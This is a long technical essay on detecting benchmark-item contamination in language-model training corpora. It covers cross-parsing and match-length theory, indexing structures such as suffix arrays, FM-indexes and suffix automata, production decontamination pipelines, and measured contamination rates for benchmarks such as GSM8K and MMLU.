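Both calculations treat text as the output of a random source. But a benchmark item is one fixed text, and if a random source did produce it, nobody knows that source's probabilities. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (Merhav, 2024) describes an alternative that Ziv and Lempel developed in the 1970s. It takes the sequence as given and examines how far an encoder with limited memory can compress it.

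The limit on memory is necessary because, without it, one could design an encoder that represents the given sequence by a single 0 and every other sequence by a 1 followed by the original. This encoder would compress the given sequence almost perfectly, but only because its designer had built that sequence into it.

Lempel–Ziv complexity measures the compressibility of any sequence. It uses the parsing rule of LZ78, the 1978 successor to LZ77, in which each phrase is the shortest string that has not yet appeared as a phrase. If a sequence of n symbols splits into c phrases, its complexity is c log₂ c / n bits per symbol. For a stationary ergodic source, the complexity converges to the entropy rate as n grows.

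Merhav's example is the word "repeat" written five times with "and" in between. LZ78 splits these 42 letters into 21 phrases, the first ten of which are r, e, p, ea, t, a, n, d, re and pe. The complexity is 21 × log₂ 21 / 42, or 2.2 bits per letter. That is high for such a repetitive text, since the maximum for seven different letters is 2.8 bits per letter. The phrases grow slowly, so the measure needs much more text before it reflects the repetition.

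### Ziv and Merhav's cross-parsing

In 1993, Ziv and Merhav extended the approach to compare two sequences. The phrase count comes from their greedy procedure, cross-parsing, which cuts the item into phrases found in the corpus.

Barnfield, Grondin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Ziv–Merhav theorem beyond Markovianity I*, give an example with two sequences of 24 symbols:

```
reference   010001011101001110010001
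parsed      011 | 00101 | 00010 | 2 | 011101001 | 0
```

The first phrase is 011 because the reference contains 011 but not 0110. The symbol 2 never occurs in the reference, so it forms a phrase of its own. The longest of the six phrases has nine symbols.

With N for the length of each sequence and c for the number of phrases, the estimator is

c log N / N.

With base-2 logarithms, the example gives 6 × 4.58 / 24, or 1.15 bits per symbol. One can think of each phrase as a pointer to a place in the reference. A pointer to one of N places takes about log₂ N bits, so describing the parsed sequence by pointers alone takes roughly c log₂ N bits.

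As the sequences grow, the estimator converges to the cross entropy, under certain conditions on the two sources. Cross entropy is the average information per token of the item, calculated with the probabilities of the corpus. It equals the item's own entropy rate plus a penalty for the difference between the two kinds of text. Benchmark questions differ from most web pages in style and subject, so cross entropy is the better quantity for contamination work and replaces H in the formula for the chance length. An item in an unusual style has a higher cross entropy, and so shorter chance matches, than one that reads like an ordinary web page.

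A corpus of n tokens is far longer than an item of m tokens, so the two lengths in the formula have to be separated. The pointer argument suggests c log₂ n / m. For the 38-word climber item, with 334 billion taken as the number of words in the corpus and four-word chance matches as before, the values are:

| Copy in the corpus | Phrases | Estimate (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.1 |
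| Whole item, with "five" for "six" and "soft" for "runny" | 5 | 5.0 |
| Whole item, with "five" for "six" | 3 | 3.0 |
| Complete copy | 1 | 1.0 |

A complete copy reduces the estimate to a tenth. The 1.0 in the last row is low because the item and the corpus share a text. Ordinary prose carries more than one bit per word when predicted only from unrelated text. Barnfield and colleagues' theorem assumes that the two sources produce their sequences independently, and a copy violates that assumption, so the 1.0 does not estimate any cross entropy.

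The method can give impossible values for short sequences. Ziv and Merhav also defined a measure of the difference between two sequences, which subtracts the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the parsed sequence from the cross-parsing estimate. In one of Merhav's examples, cross-parsing splits 01111000110 into three phrases found in 10010100110, which are 011, 110 and 00110. LZ78 splits the same sequence into six phrases when parsing it alone, so the measure is (3 log₂ 11 − 6 log₂ 6)/11, or −0.47 bits per symbol, although the quantity it is meant to estimate can't be negative. Eleven symbols is an extreme case, but benchmark items with a few dozen tokens are also very short by the standards of these theorems.

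Ziv (2007), in *On Finite Memory Universal Data Compression and Classification of Individual Sequences*, shows that better algorithms can't fully solve this problem. Some sequences are compressible as a whole, but no general-purpose compressor can shorten them at all if it handles them in separate blocks below a certain length. A contamination check has an advantage over a compressor that uses only the block, because it can use the corpus as a reference. Still, the individual-sequence theorems guarantee good results only for long sequences, so they don't give a cut-off for a 38-word question.

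### Typical matches are shorter than the formula gives

Language does not satisfy the conditions of the match-length theorem, and the Pile is finite, so the formula's errors are large. For text newer than the Pile, Merrill and colleagues measured a mean match of 4.7 tokens and a maximum of 66. With H at 1.8 bits per token, the formula predicts 21 tokens for a typical position, more than four times the measured mean. It predicts 32 tokens for the longest match among the 500,000 positions in their sample, about half the measured maximum. No single value of H can correct both errors, because changing H lengthens or shortens both predictions together.

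Typical matches are probably short because a match starts without context. A language model averages 1.8 bits per token when it predicts each token from everything before it in the document. A search for a match starts at some position in the item and ignores the text before it, so the first token may carry many more bits. In an invented example, the first token carries 10 bits and the next four carry 8, 7, 6 and 5 as context accumulates within the string. These five tokens carry 36 bits in total, and a sixth would probably push the string past the 38 bits at which it becomes unlikely to occur in the Pile. The example shows how a mean match of about five tokens is compatible with a low entropy rate.

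In the theorem, this effect at the start disappears because the first few tokens become a negligible part of the match as its length goes to infinity. But match length grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, so the effect remains important for any realistic corpus. It may shrink especially slowly for language. According to Dębowski (2023), the information that one stretch of text gives about the next probably keeps growing as a power of the length of the stretches, so even distant context continues to help with prediction.

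Convergence is slow even for much simpler sources. Jain and Bansal cite a result for sliding-window Lempel–Ziv compression of Markov sources, in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones. With a window of n symbols, the compressed size per symbol exceeds H by at least about H × log log n / log n. Using base-2 logarithms, this lower bound on the excess is about 14% of H for a window as long as the Pile and 12% for one of 15 trillion tokens.

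### The longest matches are longer than the formula gives

The best-of-m formula gives every string of L tokens the probability 2^(−LH). That is reasonable for a typical string, but the longest match in an item is likely to come from the most predictable part of the text.

Collision entropy accounts for this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that two independent draws give the same result. A source that produces the word "the" half the time and otherwise picks one of 1,024 rarer words at random has an ordinary entropy of 6 bits per word. Its collision entropy is only about 2 bits, because two draws agree slightly more than a quarter of the time, nearly always on "the". Two long texts from this source would share some runs of repeated "the" that are much longer than one would expect from the ordinary entropy.

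Dębowski explains that for sources with sufficiently short memory, ordinary entropy determines the match length at a given position, while collision entropy determines the length of the longest repeat anywhere in the text, which he calls the maximal repetition. For such sources, both lengths grow in proportion to log n.

Natural language behaves differently. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, reports that in 35 texts in English, French and German, the maximal repetition grew approximately as the cube of log n. He also compared 35 plays by Shakespeare, joined into one text, with a random shuffle of their characters. His fitted curves are 0.02498 × (ln n)^3.136 for the plays and 0.4936 × (ln n)^1.150 for the shuffle, where ln is the natural logarithm. They give these lengths:

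| Characters of text | Longest repeat, Shakespeare | Longest repeat, shuffled characters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 53 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 94 | 10 |

At a million characters, the repeats in the plays are nine times as long as those in the shuffled text. Both texts have the same letter frequencies, so the difference comes from the order of the characters.

This result bears on the 23-gram bound. Dębowski considers sources in which the probability of any continuation of n symbols is at most K × cⁿ, for some constants K and c < 1, whatever came before. He proves that the maximal repetition of such a source can't grow faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and colleagues assume a condition of this kind, with c = q^r. If the cubic growth continues indefinitely, no such condition holds for language. For any given length, there must then be contexts after which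 some continuation of that length is nearly certain. For example, the text of a software licence is close to certain after its first line.

The entropy rate alone doesn't limit how long repeats can be. Dębowski cites a theorem by Paul Shields, which implies that one can modify any stationary ergodic source to produce far longer repeats while lowering its entropy rate by an arbitrarily small amount. As the text grows, the longest repeat in the modified source keeps reaching any chosen length that grows more slowly than the text. Two sources can therefore have almost equal entropy rates, and hence almost equal typical match lengths in the long run, but very different longest matches.

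The cubic law may not apply directly to benchmark items. Dębowski measured repeats within a single body of text, where an author may reuse a refrain, a title or a stage direction, whereas a contamination check compares an item with text by other people. The curve was also fitted to texts of at most a few million characters, so extending it to trillions of tokens would be guesswork. It does show that a logarithmic law can fail badly for the longest repeats in ordinary writing, even when no benchmark has been copied.

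### A corpus is a mixture

The theorem treats the corpus as one source, but the Pile includes web pages, books, code and emails. Most of the long chance matches for an item about organic chemistry will be in text about chemistry. If such text makes up 1% of the corpus, the effective n is a hundredth of the total, which shortens the chance length by only log₂(100)/1.8, or 3.7 tokens. Differences in predictability matter more. A benchmark of programming tasks shares standard lines with millions of code files, and its chance length could be several times that of a benchmark of short stories.

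Words and phrases also occur in bursts, which makes averages misleading. Dębowski (2023) illustrates this with a repeating pattern of 10 ones followed by 990 zeros. The average distance from each one to the next is 100, as it must be under Kac's result, but nine of every ten distances are 1 and the other is 991. Similarly, a technical phrase may be absent from nearly all of a corpus and occur hundreds of times in a few documents. An item on that subject would have much longer matches than we would expect from the overall frequency of its words.

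Barnfield and colleagues note that the theory for matches between separate sources needs stronger conditions than the theory for a source matched against its own past. The cross entropy of two ergodic sources does not always exist. The logarithmic law for matches can also fail when both texts come independently from the same source, even if that source is mixing, meaning that widely separated parts of its output are nearly independent. Existing proofs cover Markov sources and some more general classes, but Dębowski's results make it doubtful that language belongs to any of them.

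### What theory can set as a threshold

Theory most reliably predicts how the chance length changes with corpus size. Suppose a researcher has measured chance matches against the Pile and wants a cut-off for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The logarithm of the corpus size grows by 5.5 bits, so the cut-off should rise by about three tokens if each additional token carries 1.8 bits, and by less than one if it carries 8. The adjustment is small even when H is very uncertain, though it could be larger for the longest matches, given the growth that Dębowski observed.

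The cut-off has to come from measurement, because the formula's 21 tokens would be far too high for typical prose, where a 15-token match is already unusual, and too low for code or legal text. A better approach is to take new texts that resemble the benchmark items in subject, style and length, and measure their longest matches in the same corpus. The cut-off can then be a high percentile of those lengths. The extra margin of log₂(1/α)/H is not a safe substitute, because it assumes that the probability of a longer match falls exponentially, and long repeats in real text contradict that assumption.

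Match length alone cannot show that a match comes from a copied benchmark item. A match far longer than the chance length is strong evidence that the two texts are not independent, but both may quote the same third text. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token passage of the Apache software licence 45,000 times in the Pile. A programming task that included this passage would have a match three times the formula's chance length, even if the task had never been published.

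## Engineering tests: searching corpora larger than any compression window

An LZ77 compressor searches only its sliding window, so the check would wrongly report a question as clean if the only complete copy appeared earlier in the corpus, outside that window.

### How far back compressors look

DEFLATE, the LZ77-type method in gzip, ZIP and PNG, has a window of only 32 KB and limits each match to 258 bytes, according to its specification from the IETF, an internet standards body. The length limit is a minor problem, because the 193-byte climber item fits into one match and a program could join the eight or so matches that a 400-word passage would need. The small window is much more serious, because gzip would miss a copy 40 KB before the end of the corpus.

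Newer compressors search further back. LZMA, the method in 7-Zip and xz, records its window size in 32 bits, so the window can't exceed 4 GB. Zstandard's format allows windows of up to 3.75 TB, according to the formula in IETF's *Window Size for zstd* (2024). An earlier draft, IETF's *Zstd Window Size* (2024), notes that the standard recommends windows of no more than 8 MB, because larger ones use more memory. In a post to a web-standards mailing list, Patrick Meenan gives the limit as 2 GB, the most that the usual zstd program accepts.

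*Infini-gram mini* indexes 83 TB of text from the Pile, the web corpus DCLM-baseline and seven web crawls from 2025. The table compares the compression windows, given in binary units, with a corpus of that size.

| Compressor | Largest window | Share of 83 TB |
|---|---|---|
| DEFLATE (gzip) | 32 KB | 1 part in 2.5 billion |
| Zstandard, usual program | 2 GB | 1 part in 39,000 |
| LZMA | 4 GB | 1 part in 19,000 |
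| Zstandard, format limit | 3.75 TB | 1 part in 20 |

The Pile, at 1.3 TB, would fit into the largest window that Zstandard's format allows, but the compressor would need more than a terabyte of memory and still might not find the longest match. Compressors save time by checking only some earlier positions. They also gain little from short matches far back, because a pointer to distant text takes almost as much space as the text it replaces.

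*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes WZIP, a compressor designed around this trade-off. WZIP looks for short matches only in recent text and requires a longer initial match before it searches further back. The team used WZIP to measure how repetitive its synthetic training text was, and used a different tool to find benchmark items.

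One could run gzip on the item with each 32 KB piece of the corpus in turn and keep the longest match. With enough overlap between the pieces, this would find every copy, but each item would need at least 2.5 billion runs. Two practical alternatives are to index the corpus and look up the items in it, or to index the items and scan the corpus once for matches.

### Indexing the corpus

The simplest index for this purpose is the suffix array, a list of all positions in a text, sorted by the text that follows each one. Merrill and colleagues put its size at 7 bytes per token, presumably five for each position and two for the token itself. That makes 2.3 TB for the Pile's 334 billion tokens. Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built on suffix arrays in 2024, takes 13 to 14 milliseconds to look up a string in the Pile, whether the string has 10 bytes or 100.

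*Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, used such an index. The researchers planned to insert chosen texts into the training data a known number of times, so they first had to remove any copies already there. For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they searched an Infini-gram index for the whole text. For a longer text of n tokens, they searched for strings of n/2 tokens that started n/4 tokens apart. An 80-token text therefore needs only three lookups, each for 40 tokens. Any copied run of at least 59 tokens contains one of the three strings, but a run of 58 may not. Measuring the match length at every position would close that gap but require about 80 lookups.

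Rusty-DAWG, Merrill and colleagues' tool, uses more space to make searches faster. Its index is a word graph, a network of states joined by arcs, in which the paths from the start state spell exactly the strings that occur in the corpus. The program reads an item one token at a time and follows the arc for each token. If there is none, it drops tokens from the left end of the current match until the next token can extend what remains. The number of steps depends on the length of the item, not the size of the corpus.

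An ordinary word graph has at most 2 states and 3 arcs per token of the corpus. Merrill and colleagues used a compacted version, which merges chains of arcs into single arcs. On the Pile, it has 0.18 states and 0.97 arcs per token and takes about half the memory of the ordinary graph. Each arc takes 26 bytes, and the whole index takes 29 bytes per token, or 9.7 TB. Building it took 30 cloud machines 24 hours. A token of the Pile averages nearly four bytes of text, so the index is about 7.5 times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* lists this ratio as 29, which is actually the number of index bytes per token.

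### How an FM-index extends a match leftwards

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a structure that Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000 and that is common in genetics. An FM-index starts from the same sorted list as a suffix array, but stores the symbol just before each position in the text instead of the full list of positions. This column of symbols is the Burrows–Wheeler transform.

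For the text "banana$", where $ marks the end, the list looks like this:

```
row   text from here on   symbol before
 1    $                   a
 2    a$                  n
 3    ana$                n
 4    anana$              b
 5    banana$             $
 6    na$                 a
 7    nana$               a
```

The index stores only the right-hand column, in compressed form, and a count of each symbol. Suppose the item is "cabana" and we want the longest match that ends at its last letter. The search works from right to left:

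1. The last letter is "a". Rows 2 to 4 start with "a".
2. The next letter to the left is "n". Two of those three rows, 2 and 3, have "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice. Rows 6 and 7 start with "na".
3. The next letter is "a". Both rows have "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice, in rows 3 and 4.
4. The next letter is "b". Only row 4 has "b" before it, so "bana" occurs once, in row 5.
5. The next letter is "a", but row 5 has "$" before it. The text doesn't contain "abana", and the longest match is "bana", with four letters.

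The index finds the new rows by counting. Rows that start with a given letter are in the same order as that letter's occurrences in the right-hand column. Before step 3, the search is at rows 6 and 7. The column has one "a" above those rows and two within them, so these two are its second and third. They correspond to the second and third rows that start with "a", which are rows 3 and 4.

Each search gives the longest match that ends at a chosen position, as Merrill and colleagues' measure does. Repeating it from every position of the item gives the full list of lengths. This is slow because the index is on disk and every step requires several scattered reads. *Infini-gram mini* reports that a 20-byte search of the Pile takes 0.18 seconds. A typical chance match of 4.7 tokens is about 18 bytes long, so the full list for the 193-byte climber item would take about 35 seconds if nobody had copied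 the item.

The phrase count is much faster to compute. The program can parse the item from right to left and start a new phrase wherever the search fails. The phrases may differ from those of LZ77, which parses from left to right, but their number is the same, because the exchange argument that proves the greedy parse optimal works in either direction. This parse passes over the item only once, so it should take about as long as a single 200-byte search, which takes 1.3 seconds on the Pile and 5.7 seconds on the 17 TB of DCLM-baseline.

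### What the indexes cost

A bare FM-index can show how often a string occurs but not where. Infini-gram mini therefore also stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array. To find the position of any other entry, the program steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored one. A second list, with every 64th entry, lets it reconstruct the text around a match, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of the corpus. The compressed column takes 0.26 times the space of the original text, and the two lists bring the total to 0.44.

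The table compares the three indexes for the Pile. The times are estimates for computing the climber item's full list of match lengths, assuming an uncopied item of 193 bytes or 50 tokens. They are based on search speeds that different teams measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Index | Size | Size relative to the text | Time for one item |
|---|---|---|---|
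| Suffix array over tokens | 2.3 TB | 1.8 | 0.7 seconds |
| Compacted word graph over tokens | 9.7 TB | 7.4 | 0.05 to 0.5 seconds |
| FM-index over bytes | 0.6 TB | 0.45 | 35 seconds |

According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), storing an internet-sized index with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month, and the new index takes 7% of the space of the original Infini-gram. At the same price per terabyte, the new index would cost $35,000 a month. The 7% seems to come from a comparison with a suffix array over bytes, which takes six times the space of the text. The saving is smaller, though still large, compared with the token-based array in the table, since the FM-index of the Pile is about a quarter of that array's size.

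Building the index for all 83 TB took the equivalent of 99 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TB of memory, or 19 hours on 137 such machines. The index takes up 36.9 TB. To reach this speed, the team ran every stage of the construction in parallel. On an 8.7 GB test file, its program took 324 seconds, while the best earlier implementation took 5,847 seconds and three times as much memory. The team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

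Searching the index needs far less hardware than building it. With the index on disk, the search program uses about 30 MB of memory. Retrieving 100 bytes around a match takes up to 2 seconds, and retrieving 3,000 bytes takes up to 4.5 seconds. A researcher can retrieve the documents containing a few hundred long matches in under an hour.

### Why splitting the corpus loses nothing

All these projects split the corpus into parts, or shards, because no machine had enough memory to index it whole. Infini-gram mini has 137 shards, and Merrill and colleagues used 30 for the Pile.

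The division doesn't change the match lengths as long as each document stays whole. A match can't cross a document boundary, so the longest match at any position of the item lies inside one document, and therefore inside one shard. That shard returns the correct length, and no other shard can return a longer one. The match length for the whole corpus is thus the maximum over the shards:

MS[i] = max(MS₁[i], MS₂[i], …, MSₖ[i]), for k shards.

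To count how often the longest match occurs, the program adds up the counts from only those shards that reach the maximum length.

The test has to take the maximum match length across shards at each position before counting phrases. Suppose one shard contains the first 19 words of the climber item, another contains the last 19, and all other matches have four words. Each shard alone gives six phrases, one long and five short, while the combined list gives two. Taking the smaller of the two shards' counts would make the item look much less copied than it is. The longest match doesn't have this problem, because the maximum over shards and positions is the same in either order.

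### Indexing the benchmark instead

Benchmarks are much smaller than training corpora, so a researcher can build the word graph from the benchmark items, keep it in memory, and match the corpus against it one document at a time. In its uncompacted form, this graph is also called a suffix automaton.

Each state of the automaton stands for a group of strings that end at the same places in the items. It also has a fallback link, which leads to the longest shorter ending that belongs to a different group. The program processes each corpus document as follows:

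```
state = start
len   = 0
for each token t of the document:
    while state has no arc for t and state is not start:
        state = fallback(state)
        len   = length(state)      # longest string in the group
    if state has an arc for t:
        state = arc(state, t)
        len   = len + 1
    best[state] = max(best[state], len)
```

At every point, len is the length of the longest string that ends at the current corpus token and also occurs in an item. For example, an item might contain "boils an egg for six minutes" and a document "she boils an egg for five minutes". If neither "she" nor "five" occurs in any item, len is 0 at "she", rises from 1 at "boils" to 4 at "for", falls to 0 at "five" and returns to 1 at "minutes". Because each token adds at most one to len and each fallback reduces it, the program averages at most about two moves per corpus token.

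The records in best belong to states, and a researcher needs match lengths for item positions. Two short steps convert them after the pass:

1. Go through the states from the longest strings to the shortest. If a state has a match, its fallback state must have one too, because every ending of a string in the corpus is also in the corpus. Set the fallback state's record to its full length.
2. For each position in an item, start at the state for the item's text up to that position and follow fallback links until a state has a match. Its record is the length of the longest match that ends there.

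The result is exact and agrees with a search of a full corpus index. Each item is followed by a separator that never occurs in the corpus, so no match can run across two items.

For 10 million benchmark tokens, or about 200,000 items the size of the climber question, the automaton has at most 20 million states and 30 million arcs. Each state stores four 4-byte numbers (its length, its fallback link, the location of its arcs and its record), and each arc takes 8 bytes, so the states need 320 MB and the arcs 240 MB, for a total of 560 MB. Storing the corpus location of each state's longest match adds 8 bytes per state and brings the total to 720 MB. This fits in a laptop's memory, although building the automaton takes some extra. Several processors can share one automaton if each keeps its own records, which take 80 MB, or 240 MB with the locations. Merging the records by taking the maximum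 loses nothing, for the same reason as with shards.

### Fixed-length searches in practice

Developers who index the benchmark usually store only n-grams of one length, which is simpler than an automaton. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training dataset, describes an index of 13-grams. The developers lowercased the benchmark text, removed common words such as "the" and "at", and filtered out exam instructions and other boilerplate. They also deleted every 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training portion, then scanned the dataset for the remaining strings, which were unique to the test items.

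Removing common words makes a 13-gram span much more of the original text. With a typical list of common words removed, the climber item drops from 38 words to about 21, and its first 13-gram spans 24 words of the original. An encyclopaedia article that contains only the item's first sentence no longer matches, which is an improvement on the GPT-3 rule. But the worksheet that changes "six" to "five" and "runny" to "soft" is now missed, because the two changes leave no matching run of 13 uncommon words.

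*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes the institute's decon tool, which uses short n-grams as starting points for longer comparisons. An index in memory links each n-gram to the benchmark items that contain it. The tool samples n-grams from a training document and looks them up. After a hit, it checks how far the overlap with each candidate item extends into the surrounding text. Expanding every hit on a very common n-gram would waste time, so the tool instead moves forward one token at a time until it finds a less common n-gram that also matches, or one that has no match.

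Sampling saves lookups but can miss short copies. If the tool checks the 8-gram starting at every s-th token, a copied run is certain to contain a checked 8-gram only if it has at least s + 7 tokens.

### The K2-Horizon pipeline

The K2-Horizon team adapted decon to check all its training data, including the 22 trillion tokens it used to train four of its six models. The team raised the length of the initial match for questions from 5 tokens to 8 so that fewer accidental overlaps would start a comparison. The tool then extends each 8-token match one token at a time. Of these published production pipelines, this one comes closest to measuring match lengths.

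The tool then scores the overlap. Rare n-grams raise the score more than common phrases do, and a short item needs a closer match to reach the same score. The team divides each item into its question, answer and any passage, so a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item. The team removes the entire document if it scores at least 0.85.

The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. At the time of the report, it had removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, counting each pair of a document and an item as one match. It was still processing two more datasets, with 8,462 documents to remove. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. That share is weak evidence of how common altered copies are, since *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search doesn't find paraphrased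 or translated items.

Starting the search from 8-grams loses little compared with a complete list of match lengths. If each word counts as one token, four evenly spaced word changes would split the climber item into runs of at most seven words, and the tool would find nothing. The complete list would hardly help either, since its longest match would be seven words and the phrase count could be as high as nine, compared with ten for the uncopied item in the earlier example. The automaton is more useful for setting a cut-off, because it also records the short chance matches that a researcher needs for comparison.

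The score is harder to interpret than a match length. The meaning of a score of 0.85 depends on how rare the n-grams are and how long the item is, so the score can't be compared directly with the match lengths that theory predicts would occur by chance, or with another team's cut-off. A team could avoid this problem by publishing the longest match for each removed document next to its score.

### Which approach is cheaper

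For a single check of a whole corpus, scanning it against an index of the benchmark should take much less processor time than indexing the corpus. Infini-gram mini's 99 machine-days amount to about 304,000 processor-hours, or 3,700 per terabyte. None of these projects reports the processor time for a suffix-automaton scan, but figures for preparing training data give a rough guide. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares three complete pipelines that extract text from web pages, filter it and remove duplicates. The pipelines took between 47 and 301 processor-hours per terabyte of input. A scan for benchmark items does less work, so a few hundred processor-hours per terabyte is a cautious estimate.

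On these figures, building the corpus index takes as much compute as 12 to 77 scans, and storing it also takes disk space. The range is rough because the processors differ and a terabyte of web pages contains less than a terabyte of usable text. Developers can also reduce the extra compute for a scan by combining it with a pass over the data they already have to make. Gowtham and colleagues, for example, ran decon over 62 million documents as a step in their pipeline.

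A developer who checks a growing corpus against the same benchmarks only has to scan the new documents and merge the results with the old ones, so repeated checks don't by themselves justify a corpus index. Such an index can also grow one shard at a time, but indexing each new terabyte takes more computing resources than scanning it.

With a corpus index, counting phrases for 1,000 new benchmark items the size of the climber question would take about an hour and a half on DCLM-baseline, even if the program processed them one at a time. Without an index, the developer has to read all 17 TB again, but can check many benchmarks in one pass by collecting them first. This works for a developer who checks its data once before training, but not for a researcher who wants to test draft questions and revise them the same day.

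Benchmark authors outside the large developers have another reason to prefer a corpus index, which is that someone else has already paid for it. The Infini-gram mini team offers a web page and an API for searching its 83 TB. The service counts occurrences of a string and does not report match lengths directly, but a program can work them out from the counts. If a string occurs in the corpus, so do all its prefixes, so the program can find the match length at each position by binary search, using about eight queries for a 193-byte item.

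However, users of such a service can't change how it treats the text. Infini-gram mini's searches are case-sensitive and include punctuation, so they would miss a copy in capital letters. To ignore case, a developer has to rebuild the corpus index, which took 99 machine-days for 83 TB. If the benchmark is held in memory instead, the developer can convert each document to lower case during the scan and rebuild only the small index of benchmark items.

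## Corpus scans: typical match lengths, copied items and false alarms on short items

Merrill and colleagues measured typical match lengths against the Pile. They took the first 1,000 tokens of 500 documents from each of several sources and looked up the match length at every position.

One source was the Pile's validation set, which the Pile's makers held back from training for testing models. Another was a set of Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. The Pile can't contain copies of these newer texts, although both may quote the same older passage. The researchers also had each of eight Pythia models trained on the Pile generate 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

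| Text | Mean match length (tokens) | Longest match (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human-written text | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pile validation set | 29.94 | 1,000 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 6.19 | 376 |
| Same 12-billion model, after a 100-token prompt from the Pile | 7.56 | 976 |
| Same 12-billion model, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lower values favour the likeliest ones.

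### Fresh text and held-back text

The training text contains complete copies of 2.4% of the validation documents, shares a run of at least 100 tokens with 13.6% of them, and shares a run of at least 50 tokens with 25.0%. Fresh text had no match longer than 66 tokens in about 500,000 positions, so duplicates are a likelier explanation for the 100-token runs than chance. If a collection holds the same page twice, one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the validation set.

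A few complete copies can dominate the mean. In a fully copied document of 1,000 tokens, the match lengths run from 1 to 1,000 and average 500.5. At 2.4% of the documents, such copies account for 12.0 tokens of the 29.94-token mean. The remaining documents would add 4.6 if they resembled fresh text, which leaves 13.3 for partial copies. The mean match length over a whole benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the number of copied items. One copied passage of 400 tokens adds about as much to the sum of match lengths as 108 copied questions of 38 tokens each.

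With the measured match length of 4.74 tokens, the chance-length formula, log₂ n / H, implies that H is 38.3/4.74, or about 8.1 bits per token. This is more than four times the 1.8 bits per token that a good language model averages, because a match starts without context and nearly all of its few tokens are hard to predict.

The 10-grams in fresh text show how large this effect is. Because 98% of them don't occur in the Pile, most must carry roughly 38 bits or more, which is at least 3.8 bits per token. If ten tokens carried only 18 bits, a typical 10-gram would occur there more than a million times.

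Duplication in the Pile hardly changes the calculation. *Infini-gram mini* cites an estimate that more than 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates. Counting only 40% of the tokens lowers log₂ n from 38.3 to 37.0 and the result from 8.1 to 7.8 bits.

### Text written by models

Text from the smallest Pythia model has a lower mean match length than fresh human text, but its longest match is almost three times as long. For the largest model, 8% of two-token strings are absent from the Pile, compared with 5% for fresh text, but 7% of 10-grams occur there, compared with 2%. Model text thus seems to contain both more unusual short sequences and more long passages from the training data.

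The mean rises with model size, but it depends more on how the model picks tokens. At temperature 0.5, 29% of the largest model's 10-grams occur in the Pile.

This matters for benchmarks with questions written by a language model. These questions may have long matches even if no document contains the benchmark, and a cut-off based on human writing would flag too many of them. The effect could be smaller in practice, because Merrill and colleagues compared each model with its own training corpus and mostly let it write without a prompt.

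### Copied items in web corpora

*Infini-gram mini* reports a search for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the researchers searched for the question without its answer options, and for reading comprehension, they searched for the passage.

Their 50-character rule labels an item suspicious if at least 20% of its substrings match and dirty if at least 80% do. The climber question has 30 such substrings. An article with only its first sentence contains five of them (17%), so the item counts as clean. The worksheet with two changed words contains nine (30%), so the item is suspicious. This ranking is more sensible than the one the older rules gave. But a copy that only changes "six" to "five" contains 19 (63%), so the item is still only suspicious. The dirty rates below therefore cover little besides complete or almost complete copies.

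The team also keeps a public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which adds newer crawls (rounds of collecting web pages) from Common Crawl, a public archive. The newest is from June 2025. The table gives the bulletin's percentages of dirty items.

| Benchmark | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl | June 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
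| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| SQuAD (passages from Wikipedia) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
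| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DCLM-baseline has the highest rates for many of the older benchmarks. The researchers suggest this is because it is larger than a single crawl and selects high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. GPQA and AIME 2024 are newer than the first two corpora, and copies of them appear only in the 2025 crawls.

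The rate for GSM8K rose from 0.7% in the previous crawl to 74.2% in May 2025, then fell to 7.3% in the next crawl. A single page or repository containing most of the test set would be enough to cause such a jump. MGSM, which reuses 250 of the GSM8K problems, jumped to 72.8% in the May crawl.

These swings make the rate for any one crawl a weak guide to what a model was trained on. Developers often combine many crawls, and an item needs to appear in only one of them. A corpus that combined the six 2025 crawls in the bulletin would contain at least 74% of the sampled GSM8K items, unless the developer filtered them out. Small differences between the figures mean little, since the rate for GSM8K in the January crawl is 5.0% in the bulletin but 5.5% and 7.6% in two of the paper's tables.

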